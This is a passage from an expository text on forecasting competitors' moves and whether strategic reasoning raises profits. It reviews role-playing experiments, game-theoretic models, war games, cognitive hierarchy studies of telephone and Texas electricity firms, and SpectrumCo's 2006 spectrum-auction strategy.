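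Playing a role also changes how people read the facts. In an experiment that Green cites, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave participants the same file on a legal dispute and told half they would represent the complainant and half the defendant. The two groups then disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. A manager who forecasts a rival's reply without playing the rival has this kind of bias in their own firm's favour. Role-playing shifts the bias towards the rival, which may be closer to how the rival's managers think.

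### What the critics said

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several comments with Green's first study. Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and two colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better with some types of conflict than with others. Gary Bolton, in "Game Theory's Role in Role-Playing", saw a place for both methods. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion.

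He chose the three later conflicts partly to answer the point about types. He looked for conflicts that game theorists had tried to predict, and found that they included civil unrest, responses to new competitors, disputes over shared resources, and contests among a few parties who know each other well. The new conflicts fitted these descriptions at least loosely. The game theorists, Bolton among them, averaged 39% on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the old ones, but the role-players averaged 63%.

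The bigger problem with the sample for a business reader is that only three of the eight conflicts are commercial, and none of those involves a firm responding to a competitor's price cut, new product or factory. The three are an argument among managers of the same company, a conflict between a supplier and retailers, and one between a bidder and its target. Most of the eight also ended in negotiation, which students in a room can imitate quite closely. Two supermarkets watching each other's price lists don't negotiate, so role-playing may lose some of its advantage there.

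A sixth conflict in Green's first study supports this suspicion, though one conflict is too little evidence to settle the matter. In Panalba Drug Policy, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and the consumers it might affect were not in the room. The game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. The game theorists' lead over students' judgement in that study was 37% to 28%, but it almost disappears without this case. Green later dropped the case because it involved no interaction, which makes sense in a test of how people deal with one another. But a board that sets a price without meeting its rivals is in some ways closer to the Panalba board than to the nurses' negotiators. The economist Herbert Gintis has argued that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets and quite differently when they deal with each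 other directly.

Critics can also doubt whether Green tested game theory at all. He defined it as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and he found no evidence that they had built formal models. In the first study they were unpaid and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, including ten minutes of reading. Five economics students read the game theorists' accounts of how they had reached their forecasts and rated their application of game theory at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Forecasters whose accounts showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

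Green replied that the game theorists knew what he was testing and that he would publish their names, so they would have built models if they had thought it would help. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) went further, arguing that the design favoured the game theorists because they had volunteered, had more time than the role-players and wanted their theory to do well, whereas some students may not have taken the exercise seriously. These are fair points, although Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had run many of the role-plays.

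They defend the test as a measure of what happens when a manager sends a game theorist a short description and asks for a prediction. They don't show how well a game-theoretic model would do with good estimates of each side's payoffs, because the descriptions contained too little information to make those estimates.

The choice of cases also affects what a test can show. Erev, Roth and colleagues argued in 2007 that one well-chosen example can prove a theory false but shows little about how useful the theory is on average. They preferred to draw games at random and count how many pairs of people a researcher would have to observe to predict behaviour better than the theory did. Green did not draw his conflicts at random, and he admitted that eight is a small number, but he compared the four that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-playing reduced the game theorists'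 errors by similar proportions in both groups, 49% and 45%, so he probably hadn't just picked conflicts that were unusually hard for them.

### Learning from similar cases

Green and Armstrong also tested a cheaper method, structured analogies. An expert lists past conflicts that resemble the current one, rates how similar each is, and notes which of the possible outcomes being considered matches how it ended. Somebody else then derives the forecast with a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome of the most similar case. This stops the expert from recalling a few cases and then forecasting from a hunch anyway.

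On the same eight conflicts, experts who used structured analogies were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts who relied on their judgement alone. In a 2007 article, Green and Armstrong reported 60% accuracy among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may already have known more about the conflict, so the analogies may not fully explain their accuracy.

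The best method depends on how many similar cases there are. A U.S. airline that expected Southwest to enter one of its routes in 2004 could have compared that entry with hundreds of earlier ones. A firm that invents a new kind of product may have no similar cases to study.

### Procter & Gamble's value pricing

Game theory's best result comes from a setting that, unlike Green's, had years of sales data and no negotiations. In 1991 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble began offering fewer temporary deals and coupons and advertising more, a policy known as value pricing. It hoped to reduce its costs and make customers more loyal. Ailawadi, Lehmann and Neslin (2001), in *Market Response to a Major Policy Change in the Marketing Mix*, followed 118 brands in 24 categories of American supermarket goods from 1990 to 1996. The table shows the average change over that period.

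| | Procter & Gamble | All competitors | Colgate | Unilever | Gillette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +20.7% | +6.2% | +67.3% | +9.0% | +68.8% |
| Deals | −15.7% | +12.6% | +39.7% | +2.2% | +11.5% |
| Coupons | −54.3% | −17.3% | +24.0% | −32.0% | +127.8% |
| Net price paid by shoppers | +20.4% | +8.4% | +2.5% | +11.5% | −7.7% |

Competitors as a whole partly matched the policy on advertising and coupons but moved in the opposite direction on deals. Unilever partly followed Procter & Gamble, while Gillette more than doubled its coupons and became cheaper. Procter & Gamble lost about 18% of its market share, or roughly five percentage points in an average category.

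Some of these changes may not have been replies. American makers of packaged goods had been moving money from advertising to promotions throughout the 1980s, so Procter & Gamble's competitors might have offered more deals anyway. But Ailawadi and colleagues found that a competitor's changes were related to how strongly the new policy affected its market share, as one would expect if they were at least partly replies.

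In 2005 Kusum Ailawadi, Praveen Kopalle and Scott Neslin published *Predicting Competitive Response to a Major Policy Change*, which tested whether game theory could have predicted how competitors and retailers responded to a new policy at Procter & Gamble. They first used sales from before the change to estimate how shoppers responded to the prices and promotions of Procter & Gamble and its competitors. They then built a model that treats the policy as fixed. In the model, a competing manufacturer chooses its price and promotions knowing that a retailer will respond, much like von Stackelberg's leader and follower. Finally, they used their demand estimates to calculate the best response for each competitor and the retailer, and compared these with what the companies had done.

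A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how such a model turns shoppers' habits into a forecast. Suppose a competitor sells 40 − 20p + 10P thousand bottles of detergent, where p is its shelf price in dollars and P is Procter & Gamble's. Each bottle costs $1 to make, and the retailer considers only its profit on this brand. Backward induction first finds the retailer's best shelf price for each wholesale price, then finds the competitor's best wholesale price given how the retailer will respond.

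| | Procter & Gamble charges $3.00 | Procter & Gamble charges $3.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's wholesale price | $2.25 | $2.40 |
| Competitor's shelf price | $2.875 | $3.10 |
| Competitor's sales | 12,500 | 14,000 |

The model predicts that the competitor will raise its wholesale price by 15 cents and that the retailer will add another 7.5 cents. If the retailer kept its margin fixed, the shelf price would rise by only 15 cents. A forecaster who ignored the retailer's decision would therefore get the shelf price wrong, even after predicting the competitor's wholesale price correctly.

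Ailawadi and colleagues compared their full model with two others. One was a version in which the retailer does not act strategically. The other, based on work by Leeflang and Wittink, estimates how competitors responded to one another in the past and assumes they will keep responding the same way. The full model had significant predictive power and did better than both.

Forecasting from past reactions is hard when a company makes a major change of policy. A competitor that ignored hundreds of one-week promotions has shown very little about how it will respond when its biggest rival almost gives up coupons. *Comments on Competitive Responsiveness*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, connected this problem with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in people's behavior under one policy may not hold under another. The game-theoretic model avoids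 part of the problem because it calculates the competitor's best response afresh. But it assumes that shoppers still respond to prices as before, and their habits may also change when most of the coupons disappear.

"Significant predictive power" means that the model's recommendations were related to what competitors did more closely than chance would explain. It doesn't measure how often the model would predict a particular competitor's move correctly, so it can't be compared with Green's 62%. The researchers built the model after the event, although they estimated demand from earlier data. They tested it against other models, not against role-players or experienced managers.

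### Where formal models have an advantage

Studies of similar settings also favour game theory. In 1998 Pankaj Ghemawat and Anita McGahan published a study of price competition among American makers of large turbine generators, including General Electric and Westinghouse. According to Green, they used historical market data and found that game-theoretic models explained behaviour better than an analysis that left out strategy. They thought game theory would forecast best where a few firms know each other well and compete repeatedly. Thomas Gruca and two colleagues had earlier modelled how established firms respond to a new competitor, and their model also fitted the evidence in more situations than an alternative did.

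Explaining past prices is easier than forecasting new ones, so testing a model on data that was not used to build it is a stricter test. Researchers have also tested a behavioural model this way, on electricity companies' bids.

Green's results and these studies conflict less than they seem to. Green tested experts who had a short description and usually less than an hour. Ailawadi and colleagues had detailed sales data and a market in which each competitor's options were fairly clear. A detergent maker that already buys such data could reasonably build a model before changing its prices permanently. Meituan could not have done the same in early 2025, because JD.com had no record in food delivery on which to base a model.

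### Four questions about a rival

Few companies use formal game theory or role-playing to forecast competitors' actions. Green cites a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners, in which 85% worked for organisations that used experts' opinions for this purpose, 8% for ones that used formal game theory, and 7% for ones that used role-playing.

Kevin Coyne and John Horn, consultants who had both worked at McKinsey, proposed something in between in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2009. They advised managers to ask first whether the rival will respond at all, which depends on whether it will notice the move, feel threatened, make a response a priority, and overcome its own inertia. The manager needs to consider which response the rival will choose only if all four answers are yes. The manager should then look only at the few options the rival is likely to consider, and judge them by the measures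 the rival itself uses, such as market share or this year's earnings.

This is still game theory, but with a much smaller tree. The four questions also correct the natural mistake of thinking a reply is likely because each step towards it is likely. Suppose a manager thinks the rival has a 90% chance of noticing a price cut, an 80% chance of feeling threatened, a 70% chance of making a response a priority, and a 70% chance of managing to act, each given the steps before it. The chance of a reply is then only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 35%. In the original price-cut example, a cut pays if the chance of a match is below 50%, so answering the questions could reverse firm A's decision.

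Coyne and Horn supported their advice with surveys and their consulting experience, not with scored forecasts. Some research on real markets fits their questions about threat and inertia. For example, Dutch brands that had lost more sales retaliated more strongly, and McKinsey's later survey showed a slow pace of new initiatives.

In the role-thinking experiment, however, people who carefully considered each party's point of view did hardly better than chance. Coyne and Horn's method may do better because it requires managers to collect facts about a particular rival, such as how it pays its executives or how long its last response took, while the forecasters in the experiment had only a description of the conflict. A manager could test the method by writing down the four probabilities before each move and later comparing them with what the rival did.

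### Business war games

In a business war game, teams of managers play their own company and its main rivals over several rounds, while another team or a computer model plays the customers. Contact Energy's trading simulation was one such game and shows the method's appeal, but Green's account of it comes from an interview with a manager who already knew the outcome. Companies also seldom publish games whose predictions proved wrong.

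Green and Armstrong's results are the best evidence for war games, but they apply only partly because the role-players in the studies were mostly students who knew nothing about the industry. Managers know far more, which should help them see what a rival can and can't do, but they may bring the firm's usual opinion of the rival into the game.

Green had a little evidence on whether experience helps. Ten people with relevant backgrounds, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, acted out the nurses' dispute in two groups. Neither group had settled after an hour and a half, but both correctly predicted what the real parties agreed. Of the other 20 groups, nearly all of them students, 16 predicted correctly. Two groups are too few for a firm conclusion about experience, but the students clearly didn't need to be experts to predict the outcome.

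The number of games probably matters more. A company that takes its senior managers away for two days will usually play once and get a single forecast. With the same money, it could describe the situation carefully, give the parts to people outside the company, and repeat a one-hour role-play ten times. If eight of the ten groups playing the rival match the price cut, the manager has learned much more than from a single game in which the rival's team matched it. The longer game may still give the senior managers something other than an accurate forecast, such as an option nobody had thought of.

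Mark Chussil, who runs a company that sells war games and strategy simulations, uses a pricing tournament in *Predicting Competitors* (2010) to discuss what he calls "delusions of predicting". Entrants choose pricing strategies for companies in a simulated industry, and a computer plays the strategies against each other. If capable people with the same facts choose different prices, a manager who works out the one sensible price for a rival may well be wrong about what the rival will charge. In a 2016 article, Chussil added that entrants who took longer to decide tended to do better.

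The tournament is better evidence for his warning than for the product he sells. The computer scores each strategy by the rules of the simulation, so a good result doesn't show that the strategy would work in a real market, or that playing such games makes people better at forecasting their rivals.

Companies can now have language models play the parts, which makes it easy to simulate a conflict hundreds of times. Green's 62% accuracy came from human role-players, and a company can't assume that models would match it. Language models seem to overestimate how logically people think in guessing games, and a simulated rival with that fault would act more rationally than a real one. Past conflicts are also a poor test of the models. Green excluded forecasts from people who had correctly identified a conflict, but a model trained on news reports may identify Alltel and CenturyTel behind false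 names without any sign of this in its output. A fairer test would use disputes that are still open and record the forecasts before they are resolved.

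## Whether firms that think further ahead do better

Forecasting a rival's reply takes time and money, so a firm needs to know whether the effort raises its profit. People who say it does may mean that firms with more strategic skill earn more, that the skill causes the higher earnings, or that firms get the skill from formal game theory. These claims need different evidence. A profitable company can afford clever analysts, so skill may go with profit without causing it. Managers may also learn to anticipate rivals from years in an industry, without using formal game theory.

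Researchers have to measure firms' strategic skill separately from their profit, because judging skill by profit would make successful firms skilled by definition. Two studies of American industries did this by fitting the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players take different numbers of reasoning steps, to firms' choices.

### Telephone companies choosing cities

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. New companies had to decide which cities to enter, and many chose the same ones and then competed for the same customers. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) studied whether some managers were better than others at guessing which cities their rivals would enter.

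An early draft that Goldfarb and Xiao circulated in 2008 describes two companies that entered very different markets. Network Plus, run by a chief executive in their thirties, had entered New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Miami by the end of 1999, and went bankrupt in 2002. Sage Telecom, run by a former executive of a long-distance company, kept to rural and suburban markets that no other newcomer had entered. It grew slowly and survived until an investment firm bought it in 2007.

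The statistical analysis covers 234 cities with between 100,000 and a million people. In the average city, 25 companies were licensed to operate in 1998 and two did. In the model, a level-0 company enters any city that would be profitable if no other newcomer came. A level-1 company expects every rival to behave like that, so it avoids the cities that look most attractive. Companies at higher levels expect a mixture of rival types and predict the number of entrants more accurately, so they are less likely to enter a crowded city or pass up an empty one.

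Goldfarb and Xiao let each company's average number of steps, τ, depend on its age, its ownership and its chief executive's background. They then chose the values that best fit the model to the actual entries. For example, the estimate of τ is higher for experienced managers if they tend to enter cities that few others enter, after allowing for population, income and the number of local businesses.

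In the 2010 manuscript, Goldfarb and Xiao estimated an average τ of 2.59. A manager with five years' experience had a τ about 26% higher than one with a single year. A degree in economics or business raised τ by about 40% for managers with little experience, but by much less for experienced managers. Only 42% of the companies licensed in 1998 survived independently until 2002. Companies with a higher estimated τ were more likely to survive, and those that did had higher revenue than the other survivors.

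The 2008 draft also used the model to estimate how many decisions companies would regret once they saw who else had entered.

| Average steps of reasoning (τ) | Decisions that companies would regret |
|---|---|
| 0 (all companies at level 0) | About 50% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3.4 (the draft's estimate for 1998) | 7% |
| 5 | 2% |

As τ rises, the mistake changes from too many companies entering a city to too few. If every company ignored its rivals, 61% of cities would attract five or more entrants. With a τ of 2, so many companies would expect heavy competition that 56% of cities would attract no entrants.

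The model guarantees some of this improvement. Its players never overestimate how many steps of reasoning their rivals take, so a deeper thinker always has more accurate beliefs. This rules out firms like those in Yang's model, which waste money because they overrate their rivals. We therefore can't use Goldfarb and Xiao's estimates to learn whether some telephone companies thought too much.

The link with survival is also indirect, because Goldfarb and Xiao calculated each company's τ from features of the company and its chief executive. They were therefore comparing survival with a weighted score for experience, education, age and ownership. Experienced managers might also be better at raising money or controlling costs, so Goldfarb and Xiao compared companies that had entered similar cities with the same number of competitors. In this comparison, managers' experience and education were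 no longer associated with better survival, which suggests that their advantage came from choosing where to enter. But experienced managers might have had better inside information about rivals' plans, or stronger companies might have hired them.

Some of the details changed between versions. In the 2008 version, managers with graduate degrees had a higher τ, and the quality of their university made no difference. In the 2010 version, managers who had attended selective undergraduate colleges had a slightly higher τ, and a graduate degree made no difference. Privately owned companies went from looking more strategic to looking less strategic. The results for experience and for economics or business degrees were more consistent, so they deserve more confidence.

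### Power companies that priced themselves out

An outsider who sees only a firm's price can't easily judge its reasoning. A power company that asks $50 for a megawatt-hour may have costs of $45 and be competing hard, or it may have costs of $30 and have badly misjudged its rivals. Economists often work out firms' costs from their prices by assuming that the firms are in equilibrium, which rules out misjudgement.

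In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues studied the Texas electricity market, where they could estimate costs directly from fuel prices and each plant's efficiency. Companies sold most of their power in advance, and the grid operator ran hourly auctions for the last 2% to 5% of power to match supply to demand. Each company submitted a schedule of how much extra power it would supply at each price, and all received the market-clearing price. Hortaçsu and colleagues examined 99 of these auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, when the market had been open for a year.

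For a company with no contracts left to fill, the most profitable schedule follows a simple rule:

price − cost = quantity ÷ s

Here s is the number of megawatt-hours by which demand for the company's power falls when the price rises by $1. The more power the company expects its rivals to offer, the larger it will think s is, and the less it will add to its cost when setting its asking price.

Suppose a company can produce power for $30 per megawatt-hour, and in a given hour its rivals leave it a demand of 2,000 − 50 × the price, in megawatt-hours. The true value of s is therefore 50, and the company does best to sell 250 megawatt-hours at $35, earning $1,250. If it believes s is only 10, it asks for an extra dollar for every ten megawatt-hours it supplies, so it sells about 83 at $38.33 and earns about $694. By underestimating how much its rivals will offer, the company prices most of its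 power out of the market, and the grid operator has to run more expensive plants instead.

Many Texas companies did something similar. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity and offered only 35, at fairly high prices. In the model, companies at level 0, the lowest level, offer nothing beyond their existing contracts, whatever the price. Hortaçsu and colleagues applied the model to 12 companies and found that the larger ones reasoned more deeply. The smallest had about a 50% chance of being at level 0 and a 35% chance of being at level 1, while the bids of the largest were close to the best response.

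They tested the model on a two-month outage at a nuclear plant in the autumn of 2002. The outage removed 2,300 megawatts of supply, so companies that paid attention to their rivals should have realised they could ask for higher prices. The three largest companies changed their bids accordingly and the three smallest did not, although both groups responded to changes in their own costs.

Hortaçsu and colleagues then re-estimated the cognitive hierarchy model without the outage months and used it to predict profits in those months. It explained 56% of the variation, compared with 25% for a model in which every company makes its best response. But the cognitive hierarchy model had an advantage, because it had been fitted to the same companies' bids in other months. If a company always offers little power, the model could predict that it would do so again, whether or not the company reasons in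 steps.

Small companies may also have had good reasons to neglect the auction. When Hortaçsu and colleagues visited some of the companies in 2004, the larger ones had big trading floors, special software and several employees with doctorates. The smaller ones had fewer staff, who mostly specialised in running the plants and had little time for bidding. A large company can spread the cost of a trading team over more sales, so its size may explain both its skill at bidding and its profit.

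Still, the Texas data give stronger evidence than the telephone data that better bidding would have raised profits. Because Hortaçsu and colleagues knew each company's costs and its rivals' bids, they could calculate what a different bid would have earned. They estimated that the best response would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than offering nothing beyond existing contracts, depending on the company. They thought this was enough to pay for a bidding team.

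The companies could have earned more without reasoning very deeply. The grid operator published everyone's combined bids two days after each auction. Hortaçsu and colleagues tested a rule under which a company assumes its rivals will repeat their bids from three days earlier and makes its best response. Every company except the largest would have earned more by following this rule, which takes only one step of reasoning and up-to-date information about rivals. Cournot's spring owners behaved in roughly this way. The calculation changes one company's bids at a time, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if they all adopted the rule.

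Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated how the cost of producing electricity would change if weaker companies became more sophisticated or handed their bidding to a larger company through a merger.

| Change | Production costs when the grid needs extra power | Production costs when it needs less power |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies reach the median company's level | −7% | −18% |
| Companies above the median reach the largest one's level | −3% | −13% |
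| Smallest and largest companies merge | −3% | −6% |
| Median and largest companies merge | +10% | +10% |
| Two largest companies merge | +18% | +49% |

The paper's introduction gives the gain from raising weak companies to the median level as 9% to 16%, slightly different from the 7% and 18% in the detailed results. Either way, improving the weakest bidders helps more than improving those that are already fairly good. Greater sophistication also adds less to a company's own profits the more sophisticated it already is. So a company that ignores its rivals has much more to gain from basic analysis than a sophisticated one has from refining its models.

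Some of these savings may go to electricity buyers rather than to company profits, since more competitive bids lower the price. The merger results also show why greater skill doesn't always make a market more efficient. When a large company takes over a small one's bidding, it makes better use of cheap plants, but when two large companies combine, they gain more power to push up prices.

### Laboratory markets

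An experiment can remove the advantage of size by giving all its participants similar resources. In *Strategic Intelligence*, Levine, Bernard and Nagel (2017) measured participants' analytic skill (the ability to solve abstract problems) and what they called strategic intelligence (the ability to anticipate competitors' behaviour and act before them), then let them compete for cash.

Some participants earned far more than others, and Levine and colleagues found that the two abilities together predicted which ones. A manager who is good at solving equations may therefore still do badly if they misjudge the people they compete against. Levine and colleagues measured the abilities before the market began, so high profits could not have produced high scores.

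This makes it more likely that skill causes profit, but doesn't prove it, because people who score well on both tests may also be more patient or try harder. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change people's skill and see whether their profits changed too.

In bargaining experiments by Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, people made much lower offers to a perfectly rational computer after instruction in backward induction, so teaching can change how people decide. But the same participants would have had to offer more to human opponents, who often reject offers they consider unfair. Learning how to divide $5 also may not help someone run a company.

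### Learning without deduction

Firms can also find a good strategy by trial and error. *Just Starting Out* (2018), by Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes, uses learning models to predict prices in a new British electricity market, where generators competed to provide a service that keeps the grid stable. At first the companies knew little about demand or how their rivals would behave. Over several years, prices settled at a level consistent with equilibrium.

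Before prices settled, models in which companies learn from what they have seen predicted the companies' behaviour better than an equilibrium model did. The companies could therefore reach the kind of result game theory predicts without working it out in advance. A newcomer that had deduced the equilibrium on the first day might have done badly, because its rivals weren't yet playing it.

Companies don't always learn from experience, though. The Texas companies had taken part in 8,760 hourly auctions before the study period began and could look up recent bids, but they offered about as much power in the second year as in the first. Hortaçsu and colleagues found very little improvement during the six months they studied. A company that doesn't assign anyone to examine its results may repeat a mistake thousands of times.

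In the telephone industry, Goldfarb and Xiao's estimate of average τ rose from 2.59 in 1998 to 4.35 in 2002. Managers may have learned from experience, but the rise could also reflect the failure of many weak companies in the meantime, or the fact that by 2002 everyone could see which cities their rivals had entered. The difference matters to a manager because, if the rise came mainly from failures, many companies did not improve even though the industry average did.

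Trial and error works best when a firm makes the same kind of decision often, sees the results quickly and can survive its mistakes, as a supermarket does when it sets weekly prices. It works less well for a telephone company building networks in a dozen cities at once, which may run out of money before it learns anything useful.

### Depth of reasoning and distance ahead

Neither the telephone study nor the Texas study measured how many future moves a company considers. The telephone model assumes that companies choose their cities at the same time, and the Texas companies submitted their bids without seeing their rivals'. A level-3 company in these models thinks about what its rivals believe now, but not necessarily about what they will do next year or how it will respond.

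Predicting rivals' simultaneous choices and thinking several moves ahead may be separate skills. A manager could be good at guessing which cities will be crowded but never consider that the established telephone company might cut its prices after the manager's firm enters. Another might plan three moves ahead but assume that every rival thinks the same way they do. Georganas, Healy and Weber found that a person's depth of reasoning in one family of games does little to predict their depth in another, so a good record in simultaneous choices is weak evidence of skill with long sequences.

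The Texas results are therefore a good reason for a firm to pay attention to its rivals, but they don't show that it should draw longer game trees. The simple rule that would have raised most companies' profits did not require them to look beyond the next auction.

### Whether game theory supplies the skill

In both industries, companies whose managers had studied economics or business tended to reason more deeply, by the models' estimates. In the Texas study, the apparent effect of company size fell by about four-fifths after Hortaçsu and colleagues allowed for whether a company's trading staff had a degree in economics, business or finance. Large companies may bid well partly because they hire people with this training.

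But those degrees cover much more than game theory, and people who choose to study economics may already be good at this kind of reasoning. The Texas comparison covers only 12 companies, and Hortaçsu and colleagues had to make their best guess at who had run the bidding, using LinkedIn and other public sources. In the telephone industry, experience seemed to substitute for a degree, which suggests that formal study is not the only way to acquire the skill.

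Auctions of radio spectrum show game theory at work more directly, because bidders often hire economists to advise them. The best-documented example is the American government's 2006 sale of 1,122 licences for mobile services. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, described how SpectrumCo, a group of cable television companies, bought almost nationwide coverage for much less than its competitors paid. All three had advised SpectrumCo, so they were describing their own success.

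### SpectrumCo's problem

SpectrumCo wanted to enter the mobile phone business, which required licences in every major city. The government auctioned them all at the same time, over many rounds of rising bids. SpectrumCo risked spending billions on licences in the middle of the country and then finding it couldn't afford New York or Los Angeles. Economists call this risk the exposure problem.

Bulow and colleagues give the example of a buyer that needs two licences, A and B. The pair is worth 10 to the buyer, but either licence alone is worth nothing. The price needed to win A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the price needed to win B anywhere from 0 to 6.

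If A sells first, the buyer can work backwards. Once it owns A, it will always want B, which will cost 3 on average. Winning A is therefore worth 7 minus its price, so the buyer should stop bidding at 7. If B sells first, the buyer expects to pay 5 for A afterwards, so it should stop bidding for B at 5.

| How the licences sell | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|
| Buyer wins both, whatever they cost | 2.00 |
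| B sells first | 2.08 |
| A sells first | 2.45 |
| Buyer controls how fast both prices rise | 2.53 |

The buyer does better if it learns the more uncertain price before it has to commit. So in the ninth round, SpectrumCo doubled the prices of the large regional licences covering the Northeast and the West to find out early whether it could afford the expensive coastal licences. It expected other companies to outbid it, and they did.

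The move also pressured a group of satellite television companies that wanted a national network too. They had about two hours to decide whether to raise their bids by hundreds of millions of dollars. They soon withdrew without buying any licences.

### Forecasting the final prices

SpectrumCo also had to predict how high prices would go. Its advisers found they could do this early in the auction by adding up every company's bids, including those not currently winning.

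Suppose two companies have $100 million each to spend on ten identical licences. When each licence costs $10 million, both companies can bid for all ten. Their bids add up to $200 million, although only $100 million can win. When the price reaches $20 million, each company can afford only five licences, and the sale raises $200 million. So when prices are still at half their final level, the total of all bids already equals the amount the sale will raise.

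The method depends on companies having fixed budgets and being willing to switch between licences. In the 2006 sale, total bids peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11 of 161, and the sale raised $13.9 billion. From round 15 on, a forecast based on total bids would always have been accurate to within 10%, even though the winning bids in round 15 were still 40% below their final total.

By then the large regional licences had attracted so much of the available money that the smaller ones were likely to sell cheaply. SpectrumCo switched to the smaller licences before any other major bidder. It paid an average of 45 cents per megahertz for each person covered, while the four other largest buyers paid an average of 68 cents. SpectrumCo spent $2.38 billion on its licences, and Bulow and colleagues calculated that they would have cost over $1.1 billion more at the prices those four paid.

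### How much of the saving came from the advice

The $1.1 billion is the difference between what SpectrumCo and its largest competitors paid, which isn't necessarily what the advice was worth. Without the advice, SpectrumCo might still have switched to cheaper licences, or it might have left the auction like the satellite group. Other buyers also found bargains. The 734 smallest licences sold for an average of about 42 cents, slightly less than SpectrumCo paid overall but more than it paid in the five biggest markets.

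Bulow and colleagues acknowledged that luck played a part, but argued that their strategy had put SpectrumCo in a position to be lucky. SpectrumCo bought its licences cheaply, but it never built a national network or entered the mobile market as planned. In 2011 it agreed to sell the licences to Verizon for $3.6 billion, at a profit.

The strategy was also only partly game-theoretic. The decision to raise the coastal prices early came from reasoning about a sequence of moves, and is one of the few documented cases of a company doing this with real money at stake. The price forecast relied more on a pattern in the data, which Bulow and colleagues also found in earlier American auctions. In eight of the ten they examined, total bids reached 90% of the final revenue while the winning bids were still below half of it.

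The method failed badly in the next big sale, in 2008. Total bids peaked at $25.6 billion, but the sale raised only $19.6 billion. Much of the gap came from Google, which had bid $4.7 billion for a national package of licences. Google had persuaded the government to make the winner open its network to other companies' devices and software if bids reached a minimum price. After bids reached that price, Google stopped bidding as soon as Verizon outbid it. Many people had expected this, so an adviser who thought about what Google wanted could have corrected the forecast.

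Auctions suit this kind of analysis better than most markets do. In the 2006 auction, the rules limited what companies could do, and every bid was public and binding. SpectrumCo could watch its rivals for several rounds before making its most important decisions. Albert Heijn lacked these advantages when it started its price war, because no set rules limited how its rivals could respond or determined when the contest would end.

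One successful client is also not enough to judge the advice. Companies in large spectrum auctions regularly hire experts, so some of SpectrumCo's competitors probably had good advisers too. Advisers have more reason to publish a success than a failure, and a client that overpaid may not let them discuss it. If twenty companies received worthless advice and half of them happened to pay less than average, their advisers would still have ten successes to publish.

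### What a fair test would need

The best way to find out whether game theory helps managers would be to teach it to a randomly chosen group and compare their firms' later profits with those of similar firms. None of the studies of telephone companies, power companies or spectrum bidders did this. Without random choice, training and profits could be linked simply because large, successful firms hire better-trained people. Managers at the comparison firms should take a different course, such as one on customers and costs, because any course might make managers think more carefully.

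Competition makes such a trial harder to interpret than most. Suppose a trained manager wins business worth 2 in profit from an untrained rival. The gap between their profits grows by 4, although the trained firm has gained only 2. If the researchers later train the rival too, the advantage may disappear. They could avoid comparing rivals by training every firm in some local markets and none in others, but they would then be measuring the effect of training all the competitors in a market. If training taught every firm in a town that rivals will match its price cuts, profits might rise because the firms had stopped competing and customers were paying higher prices.
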